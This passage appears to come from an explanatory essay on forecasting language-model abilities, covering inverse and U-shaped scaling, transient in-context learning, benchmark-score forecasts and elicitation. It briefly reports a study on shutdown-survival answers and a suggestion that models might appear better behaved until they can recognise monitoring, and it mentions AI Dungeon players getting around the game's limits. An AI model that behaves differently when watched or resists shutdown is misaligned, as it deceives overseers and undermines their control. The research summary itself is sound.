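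A flat average can also hide opposite trends on different questions. If accuracy on easy questions rises from 40 to 50 per cent while accuracy on hard ones falls from 20 to 10, the average stays at 30. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found this pattern in 56 models tested on six multiple-choice tasks known for abrupt gains, including MMLU. They sorted the questions by how much probability the smaller models assigned to the right answer. On the hardest questions, performance fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and then rose again. These changes roughly cancelled out among the smaller models, and the overall score began to rise sharply at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started rising again.

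These curves are based on a version of the Brier score that uses only the correct option's share of the probability. Under this continuous metric, the average score still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, but the rise became smooth on a set of questions in Persian.

Wu and Lo attribute the U-shape on hard questions to distractors. In their example, a physics question about where heat "doesn't flow from", small models gave the right option a probability of 0.18 and gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". But another wrong option also got 0.29, so the example is weak evidence that the models had overlooked the negation. For the easy questions, they point to double descent, in which a network starts to overfit its training examples as it grows, then improves again at still larger sizes.

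Part of the split between easy and hard questions may come from how the questions are sorted. Very small models spread their probability almost evenly over the options. If slightly larger models become more confident without becoming more accurate, the questions on which they happen to favor the correct option will count as easy and the rest as hard. Performance on the two groups will then diverge, whatever the questions are about. This doesn't explain why performance on the easy questions later falls and recovers.

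### An ability that fades during training

In transient scaling, a model stops being able to do something it could do earlier in the same training run, even as its loss keeps falling. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers trained small transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each prompt contained eight labelled images and a final one to label. The model could either copy the label from the three examples that showed the same character as the final image, or memorise each character's label, which stayed the same throughout training.

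The researchers measured copying by giving characters random labels that held only within a single prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose to a peak and then gradually declined, while the network slowly got better at a test it could solve only with memorised labels. An earlier study of the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, so the ability had looked permanent. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

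Singh and colleagues propose that the two strategies compete for space inside the network. Wider networks, which have more space, kept the copying ability for longer, while deeper ones did not. When the training data allowed only one strategy, extra width helped networks memorise but did not consistently help them copy. This suggests that width had preserved copying by reducing the competition.

Weight decay, the penalty that grokking also depended on, stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained the model. It helped when they applied it to the layers thought to store memorised information, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. They suggest, but did not test, that memorising eventually replaces copying because attention never singles out the matching images perfectly, so copying always leaves slightly more loss.

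Two later papers, both cited in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), refine this account. One describes transient structure in transformers that learn linear regression from their prompts. The other explains both the rise and the fall of in-context learning by "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition between strategies.

When Singh and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had documented in-context learning fading during the training of a large language model, and they think the statistics of language may be the reason. In their experiments, in-context learning lasted longer when there were more classes, or when a few classes were common and many were rare. Words have both properties. But a delay does not rule out fading in longer training, and developers now train small models on far more text than the scaling laws recommend for a fixed budget. A developer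 who watched only the loss would not notice the ability fading.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models can also be scaled by the amount of text they write before answering. More reasoning usually helps, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which it makes answers worse. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85 and 90 per cent when it reasoned at length. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

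The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for a certain amount or by sampling five answers to each question and ranking them by length. Accuracy often fell more with length in the ranking. With five distracting statements in the fruit question, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70 per cent for its shortest answers to 30 per cent for its longest. But a model may produce a longer answer because it has already made a mistake, so a long wrong answer does not prove that length caused the error. The drops that followed a request for more reasoning are better evidence of cause, but they were less consistent. On logic puzzles, for example, longer answers were less accurate in the ranking, but asking for more reasoning improved the results of some models.

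The effect of longer reasoning also depended on the task and the model. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests did not fall. On questions about being shut down, the share of answers expressing no wish to survive fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 as it reasoned for longer, but rose from 72 to 76 per cent for o3.

According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning, peaks and then declines. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the peak at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that only wastes tokens from reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. A method that only saves tokens may therefore not prevent these errors.

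### Declines in newer models

Inverse scaling with model size also persists. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 open models that process both images and text, from four families. Within each family, the largest model usually had the best or nearly the best average score. But in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on narrower subtasks, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. On a jigsaw task, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters got 84 per cent right and the one with 32 billion got 62 per cent. On the same task, the Molmo 2 model with 4 billion parameters got 79 per cent and the one with 8 billion got 59 per cent.

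Many of the 375 cases could be due to luck. If two equally good models disagreed on 40 questions, the smaller one would, by chance, lead by at least five about one time in five. Only 133 cases passed an ordinary significance test, even before correction for the number of comparisons. Stronger evidence comes from the 13 subtasks that showed the pattern in at least three of the four model families. Most of the affected curves went both up and down as models grew. Some dips may come from differences in training data between model sizes, or from changes with size in the chance that a training run learns the skill, as in Zhao and colleagues' account of variation between seeds. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, and some of the failures might have disappeared with those modes on.

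*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger gap on 115 benchmark problems, where small models averaged 66.1 per cent and large ones 41.5. However, the study chose these problems because small models did better on them, which partly explains the size of the gap.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) offers a clearer mechanism. It tested language models on forecasting quantities whose growth accelerates and may then collapse. In one test, the models were given data from the early growth of simulated epidemics that later died down. More capable models, as ranked by an index of benchmark results, made worse forecasts (a rank correlation of −0.62) because they identified the exponential trend and extended it too far. When growth was linear before a similar crash, more capable models did better (+0.61). In a forecast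 of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6's response noted that a currency reform might end the crisis, but its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers chose those series for their collapses, but the pattern also held in 1,339 measles seasons not selected this way. Results from two sizes of Llama 3.1 suggest that both scale and post-training contribute to the pattern. Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the trend for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation.

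Whether the decline was visible depended on the metric. Suppose cases stand at 1,000 and later fall to 100. Two models each give a 70 per cent chance that cases will exceed 1,000, but one puts the top of its likely range at 5,000 and the other at 5 million. Both get the same score on a yes-or-no question about exceeding 1,000, but the second does far worse when the whole range is scored. On a benchmark based on a strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions and worse on long-range forecasts of the underlying numbers. The coarser score hid this decline, much as coarse scores hid gradual progress in the metric argument.

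### Forecasting from the falling side of a U

A forecaster who had seen only the decline in performance on hindsight neglect could not have told from the curve that it would reverse. Both the tasks that recovered in PaLM and those that kept getting worse had shown inverse scaling in the contest.

Accuracy far below chance was itself a clue, because a model needs some skill to choose the wrong answer consistently. In the distractor formula, once a model has fully learned the distractor, its accuracy equals its true skill t and can't fall further unless that skill declines. The formula doesn't predict when accuracy will recover.

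Knowing why performance on a task worsened with scale was of limited help in predicting whether it would recover. McKenzie and colleagues argue that recovery is plausible for tasks with distractors or misleading examples, since a capable enough model can work out the real task, but harder to predict for tasks involving strong priors or imitation. In PaLM, both tasks with misleading examples improved at the largest size, but only two of the four distractor tasks and two of the four strong-prior tasks recovered.

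Testing the smaller models with different prompts would have been more informative. When Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt, performance no longer declined with model size on any of the four tasks where it had kept declining. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, PaLM was almost perfect on modus tollens at every size, including sizes that failed with the ordinary prompt. A forecaster who had tried this on the smaller models would have known that they could already do the task. That is good evidence that a recovery is possible, but it does not show how large a model must be to do the task without such an example. The method also requires someone who understands the task well enough to write the example.

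Wu and Lo tried to forecast the recovery. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the size at which scores took off, then averaged the two curves and converted the result into accuracy. This predicted the rise on MMLU, which a standard S-shaped curve missed. But they had located the take-off by looking at the complete results, and they chose curve shapes to match patterns they had already observed. For the hard questions they used a parabola, which has to turn upwards if it fits a decline that is levelling off. Someone forecasting during the decline would not know where the take-off was, or whether a parabola was the right choice.

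Forecasting errors are more dangerous on the rising side of an inverted U, because every result so far is encouraging. For example, models trained with less than 10^21 operations improved steadily at the prompt injection task. A trend can also reverse more than once. On the task of repeating sentences without correcting them, the accuracy of Anthropic's largest model fell, recovered and then fell again within a single training run. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that deception could follow a similar course, with models appearing better behaved as they grow until they can recognise when someone is monitoring them.

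## Forecasting the abilities that are measured

If some models have already taken a test, a developer can try to forecast a larger model's score on it before training that model. The usual method has two stages. First, the developer fits a scaling law to small training runs and extends it to predict the larger model's loss, either on general text or on the test's correct answers. Second, the developer uses the models that have already taken the test to work out which score goes with which loss.

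### How errors grow between loss and score

The curve from loss to score is usually S-shaped, because scores start at chance and level off near 100 per cent. As a made-up example, suppose that the small runs follow

loss = 1.7 + 0.9 × (C / 10^20)^−0.15

where C is the number of operations used in training, and that existing models suggest

score = 100% / (1 + e^(20 × (loss − 2.0)))

The last two columns of the table give the score if the loss forecast is off by 0.04 nats, or about 2 per cent.

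| Training operations | Predicted loss | Predicted score | If loss is 0.04 higher | If loss is 0.04 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.34 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10^22 | 2.15 | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| 10^23 | 2.02 | 40% | 23% | 60% |
| 10^24 | 1.93 | 80% | 65% | 90% |

The error hardly affects the score at 10^21 operations, but at 10^23 it moves the score by 17 to 20 percentage points. This is because each 0.01 nats of loss changes the score by 5 points on the steepest part of this curve.

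In the second stage, if the midpoint of the S-curve is really at 1.96 or 2.04 instead of 2.0, the score at 10^23 operations moves just as far. If the errors in both stages shift the score in the same direction, the true score could be as low as 12 per cent or as high as 77. The midpoint is also hard to estimate from small runs. A developer whose largest run used 10^21 operations would have seen only scores near zero, which fit a midpoint of 1.8 about as well as one of 2.0.

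### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI published two forecasts in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The first was of GPT-4's loss on a body of code kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very close. The second forecast was for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI extended a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that work), using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

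OpenAI's coding forecast left out the 15 hardest problems on the test and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published the curve for one group, where the forecast was accurate. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI also warned that results on individual problems can get worse with scale even when the average improves smoothly. The method works only on problems that small models solve at least occasionally. Outsiders cannot reproduce the forecast because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training computation.

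*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-stage method for the largest version of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of computation to the loss on the right answers to ARC Challenge, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It then fitted an S-curve relating that loss to accuracy. The full model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its score.

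The second stage extrapolated over a shorter range than the first, because Meta fitted the S-curve to the older Llama 2 models as well as the small runs. The largest Llama 2 model had used about a forty-fifth of the new model's computation, and some of the older models' scores were already well up the curve. Meta showed the forecast only for ARC Challenge, so the result demonstrates that the method can work over a long range, but not how often it does.

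Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that two stages compound each other's errors, and that forecasters should go straight from computation to score. Their formula is

−ln(score) = A / C^α

where A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. It has the same shape as the formula behind PassUntil, the method that measures tiny success rates by repeated attempts. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero. If each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side, a model that scores 20 per cent is followed by models that score 45, 67 and 82.

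The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K word problems. The team reports that the direct formula extrapolated better than the two-stage method on the same runs. But they fitted it only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it cannot forecast an ability that no existing model shows.

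### Averages and single tasks

An average score over many tests is easier to forecast than the score on a single test. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI measured the difference in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) by extrapolating scores across a tenfold increase in training computation. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult BIG-bench tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. His forecasts for individual BIG-bench tasks were off by an average of 18 points, which was still much better than chance.

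Average scores are predictable partly because language models differ in only a few ways, at least on popular tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and looked for the weighted combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all eight, accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation. A second, which emphasised mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97 per cent.

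Within each family, the first combination rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of computation. After correcting for this, Ruan and colleagues could put all the models on one curve. This helps when data are sparse, since a single family usually has only three to five sizes.

The researchers tested the idea on four BIG-bench tasks that others had classed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. With so many models, the jumps in performance became smooth S-curves. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones far better than training computation did. The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The forecasts held up, which is stronger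 evidence than a good fit to models that already existed.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted results on tasks where a model acts as an agent over many steps. They predicted GPT-4's score from the results of models that did much worse, and programming ability contributed heavily to the prediction. They could even use weaker models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting helps on word problems, a benefit that had looked emergent because only large models showed it.

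The method is limited because it predicts one score from others, which a developer who has not yet trained the model must first forecast. Another limit is that some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance on the emergent tasks. The figure of 97 per cent covers only eight popular benchmarks, and a narrow skill that none of them require would not show up in the calculation. The figure therefore does not show that three numbers describe nearly everything a model can do.

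### How often simple trends hold

Successful forecasts are more likely to get published than failures, so it helps to look at a whole set of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether scores followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) fitted closely. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, went both up and down, rose suddenly, had no trend, or were too noisy to fit.

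The 39 per cent includes only tasks that follow one simple form, a straight line. It probably understates how many tasks a forecaster could predict, because those with sudden rises count as failures even though an S-curve might fit them. But the tasks were well known, and a forecaster who assumed a straight line would have been wrong on most of them.

Small changes in set-up also changed the trends. A developer who compares models trained on different text has to measure their loss on some common text, and the choice of that text can determine the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another collection of mostly web text. The two groups had the same trend on HellaSwag when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared much better when it was measured on computer code. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the same switch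 reversed which training data looked better.

Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, and three of them showed a different trend there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the first study but improved smoothly in the second, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed a trend only in the first study, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. So part of the irregularity comes from how researchers test models. Lourie, Hu and Cho therefore limit their conclusion to current practice and acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem.

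Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is even harder to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues measured this effect on ARC Challenge by calculating, for each question, how closely the result correlated with training computation across the models of a family. When they used the log-likelihood of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 on about 90 per cent of the questions. When they used the right option's share of the probability among the available options, it was above 0.75 on only about 40 per cent. Converting these shares into right or wrong answers lowered the correlations further.

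A larger test does not necessarily fix this, because the effect may not average out across questions. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.3 on every question, it scores 100 per cent when it divides the rest evenly among three wrong options, and zero when one of them always gets 0.5. The loss on the right answer and the average probability of a wrong option are the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to know how the model divides its probability on individual questions.

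Yet some forecasts for whole multiple-choice tests have been good. On ARC Challenge, the test that Meta forecast for Llama 3, the direct formula of Krajewski and colleagues was off by only 0.7 percentage points. Perhaps the way a model divides probability among wrong options also changes gradually if the data and training method stay the same. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right option, those of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question separately, and leave open whether anyone could do so accurately.

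### Bends beyond the data

A straight line or a single S-curve cannot describe a score that changes direction. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one join, or break, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here y is the error, x is the scale, a is the floor, and b sets the height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, the error above the floor falls with slope c₀ before the break at scale d, and with slope c₀ + c₁ after it. A smaller f makes the break sharper. If c₁ is negative and large enough, the error rises after the break. The formula can also fit curves that get worse before they get better.

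This formula gave the best extrapolations on 75 per cent of 20 language tasks, while no rival did so on more than 10 per cent. In the Apple team's comparison, however, it beat their simpler power law on six of the 12 tests and lost on the other six.

The formula can fit a bend in the data, but it cannot be used to predict a sharp one from earlier points. If f is 0.1 and c₁ is 1, the error above the floor differs from an unbroken power law by only 0.01 per cent halfway to the break, and by 3 per cent nine-tenths of the way there. Until then, ordinary variation between runs would hide any sign of the break, and curves with breaks in very different places would fit the data equally well.

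Caballero and colleagues demonstrated this with small transformers that learned four-digit addition. They varied the number of training examples and averaged more than 1,000 seeds at each setting. The break in the curve came at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the curve correctly only if the data included runs with at least 720. Even with noise-free simulated data, they still needed points at 415 or above, so more seeds would not have let them extrapolate much further. Flat curves pose the same difficulty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that a flat stretch can mean either that improvement is nearly over or that a steep improvement has yet to begin.

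### Forecasts from scores near zero

When every existing model scores at chance, a forecaster needs some other evidence about the ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get it by training small models on the task itself. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear at a higher loss, and therefore in a weaker model, than prompting does. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They fitted the threshold loss E as

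E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + c

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and c are constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which larger models should start to improve without fine-tuning.

The team tested this on OpenLLaMA, a public family with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Checkpoints of the smallest model scored at or very near chance on all four tests, which included MMLU and GSM8K. From these checkpoints, the researchers predicted thresholds within 0.1 nats of those they later measured in the larger models. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful forecast. On MMLU, they could predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass it. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K and only about two on the other two tests.

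Those leads are small, and the standard for success was loose. By Hoffmann's formula, lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times as much computation, so a forecast that barely counted as successful could have been wrong by as much as its whole lead. This comparison is rough, because loss depends on the data. Snell and colleagues contrast their result with OpenAI's thousandfold lead on HumanEval, which was for an ability that the smaller models already had.

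They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which the Llama 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16 per cent of the problems. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to improve at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never trained one that large, so the prediction remains untested.

In a newer method, the forecaster gives the model help instead of training it. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show the model part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with some words hidden. A model that scores zero on the original problem may succeed when it sees half the solution. The researchers found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help had much the same effect as a larger model. They fit a single S-curve to

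β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the amount of help and the three β values are constants. Setting H to zero then gives a forecast for the original test.

The most detailed experiment used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23. That model scored 25.9 per cent. The forecast was within 3 points, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several families and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method sometimes failed completely. Given only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted a score near 100 per cent on competition mathematics for a larger model that scored 12 per cent, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

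A thousandfold lead on an ability that small models barely have is much longer than fine-tuning achieved, but it depended on favourable conditions. The GSM8K forecast used a different kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solutions helped to choose each token. For an ability at the frontier, there may be no stronger model. The forecast also relied on several random seeds at most sizes. With only the original runs, which mostly had one seed each, the average error across nine such forecasts rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The headline results exclude families in which every model scored zero, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. Every version of the method also requires a correct worked solution to each problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect such tests to become harder to write as models improve.

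### Forecasts during a training run

A developer who has already started the large run can use its early results to forecast the rest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve. The network learned from 144 public training runs, each tested on 66 tasks. After seeing the first 20 per cent of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. S-curves based on average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss.

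The network receives the probability that the model gives to each of 256,000 words, so it can detect differences that are lost in an average. Two other versions, one given only past accuracy and one given average probabilities, did worse. This fits the evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability.

An error of 2 points is small partly because many of these scores hardly moved. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training runs gave an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the network. A forecast that begins a fifth of the way through a run also comes too late to help decide whether to start it, though it could still help decide whether to stop it.

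### Trends over calendar time

Governments and companies often want to know when a model will reach some level of ability. The answer depends on how quickly developers add computation and improve their methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to separate these two effects. Using thousands of post-trained models, they estimated the score that only the best 2 per cent of models exceed at each level of pretraining computation. At 10^24 operations, this score was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

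They then checked whether more than 2 per cent of newer models scored above the old boundary. On four of the six tests the boundary hardly moved, but on mathematics it kept rising, so the same amount of pretraining produced more mathematical ability over time. Post-training is a plausible reason, since models without it scored far below the boundary in mathematics but close to it on tests of knowledge. The evidence that the boundary is stable on the four tests is only short-term, because each check covered the following three months.

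The best-known calendar trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on its largely software tasks.

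The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to a little over seven hours by November 2026. By then, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, equivalent to doubling every 4.2 months since March 2025. The comparison is approximate because the tasks changed, but the old trend was clearly too slow, which shows that even a trend averaged over many tasks can change.

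In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, but that Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend. DeepMind attributed the higher score to more computation and organisational investment, and saw no significant speed-up from using AI in its own research. In late November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build newer models was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

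These explanations lead to different forecasts, though one model's score is consistent with both. If Argon scored higher because it used more computation, its score could be above the calendar trend and still on the usual curve for its computation. Progress would then return to the old rate once computation stopped growing faster than before. If AI is speeding up research, later models should score further and further above the calendar trend.

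## Abilities that nobody has thought to measure

Forecasting a score requires a test. Someone has to write the questions, settle the right answers and try them on at least a few models. Much of what a model can do has no such test, and there is an argument that smooth curves give no warning of those abilities:

1. To plot a smooth curve for an ability, a forecaster needs a named task, test items with known answers and a score that gives credit for partial success.
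2. In the published cases, researchers chose these after someone had already seen the ability.
3. Some abilities that matter will not be on anyone's list of tasks before a model has them.
4. For those abilities, a smooth curve may exist in principle, but it gives no warning because nobody can plot it in time.

An ability can go unpredicted even if it improves steadily with scale, because researchers who discover it late can plot its earlier progress only by going back to older models.

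The premise about what a curve requires is nearly true by definition. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes prediction as its own research field, defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car will arrive safely. Partial credit is the easiest of the three requirements to drop, since PassUntil can detect tiny success rates under all-or-nothing scoring by making many attempts. But PassUntil still needs a named task and a way to check the answers.

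The premise about published cases fits the metric argument, which was based on rescoring tasks where others had already found jumps. The premise is too strong for some of the forecasts. For example, Snell and colleagues made a prediction for a programming test that even the largest Llama 2 model almost always failed. Still, that ability had a name and a test, so the forecasters knew what to look for.

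Nobody can support the third premise with a current example, because they would have to think of the ability first. The evidence has to come from abilities that people overlooked in the past.

### Unmeasured, unelicited and unmeasurable

There are several ways to miss an ability, and they call for different remedies:

- An ability is unmeasured if no test for it exists. Someone has to think of the task.
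- It is unelicited if a test exists but the way of giving it does not bring the ability out. Better prompts, fine-tuning or tools may help.
- It is unmeasurable if people do not agree on what counts as a right answer. More testing does not settle that.

Poetry is an example of the last kind. Ganguli and colleagues published more than 3,000 samples that a language model produced when prompted with modern and contemporary poems. They found some of the imitations impressive but had no formal evaluation of them, and they expect abilities of this kind to be hard to study systematically. A developer could ask a panel of judges to rate such poems and then forecast the average rating, but that would be a forecast of the panel's taste. Loss on existing poems doesn't help much either, because a good new poem need not resemble any of them.

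### "Let's think step by step"

Reasoning in steps is the best-known example of an ability that a model has but doesn't show until it is prompted in the right way. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), researchers tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When they asked directly for the answers to MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several steps, it got 17.7 per cent right. They then put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, let it write out its reasoning, and fed that reasoning back with a request for the final number. With no change to the model, accuracy rose to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on the harder GSM8K problems.

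The exact words made a large difference on MultiArith:

| Words added before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |

Accuracy rose steeply with model size among the larger models when the sentence was added, but stayed mostly flat without it. A forecaster who didn't know to add the sentence would therefore have predicted little improvement, even with a good test and a score for every model. The sentence improved the original GPT-3 models in the same way, two years after OpenAI had introduced them.

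One of the gains in the study apparently came from the answer format rather than hidden reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the added sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. But when the researchers only reworded their request for the final answer, the model scored 54.3 per cent without any reasoning. The same change hardly affected the arithmetic results.

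A score from one prompt is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do. The automated prompt search in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) found a wording that raised the same model's MultiArith score from 78.7 to 82.0 per cent. Kojima and colleagues had reached 93.0 per cent by including eight worked examples with their reasoning in the prompt.

This trick is now obsolete because developers train models to reason. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and the required format but did not prescribe how to reason. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its answers became much longer. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues found in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025)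 that asking reasoning models to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20 to 80 per cent more time.

Elicitation still matters for these models. Late in DeepSeek's training run, accuracy and answer length both jumped when the company doubled the maximum answer length. An evaluator who sets this limit too low could underestimate a reasoning model, as earlier evaluators underestimated GPT-3.

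### A forecaster in 2019

Suppose a forecaster in 2019 knew exactly how the loss of future language models would fall, and was asked what a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2, OpenAI's model of that year, would be able to do. The forecaster would probably predict more fluent text, better translations and more correct answers to factual questions, because researchers were already testing models on these. It is less clear that the forecaster would predict the ability to learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, with no further training.

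Researchers had tried to use this ability, in-context learning, before GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, they had already specified tasks in GPT-2's prompt, though it scored only 4 per cent on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The GPT-3 team thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with scale, and presented GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore overstates the surprise when it describes the ability as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise" in GPT-3.

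A well-informed forecaster could have listed in-context learning as an ability to measure, based on GPT-2's weak results and a guess about scale, but the loss curve alone would not have suggested it. Its importance would have been even harder to foresee, since on most tasks GPT-3's larger versions gained more from examples in the prompt than its smaller ones did. A forecaster who left out in-context learning would have had little chance of listing chain-of-thought prompting, which builds on it, even with perfect predictions of loss.

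### Predicting who will reoffend

An ability can also stay unknown after training until somebody types the right input. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned GPT-3. Players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's full range of abilities.

The team also ran its own experiment on predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. The researchers chose this task because the harm is so plain, and they do not think anyone should use language models for it. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, recorded who had reoffended, and included risk scores from COMPAS, a proprietary algorithm.

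Each prompt began with 50 randomly chosen cases and their outcomes. It then gave a defendant's sex, age, current charge and criminal record, and ended with the question of whether the person would commit another crime. The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No", and ran the test with and without the defendant's race. The largest model had 52 billion parameters.

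Among people who did not reoffend, the last column of the table gives the share of Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend divided by the same share for white defendants. A value of 1 would mean equal error rates.

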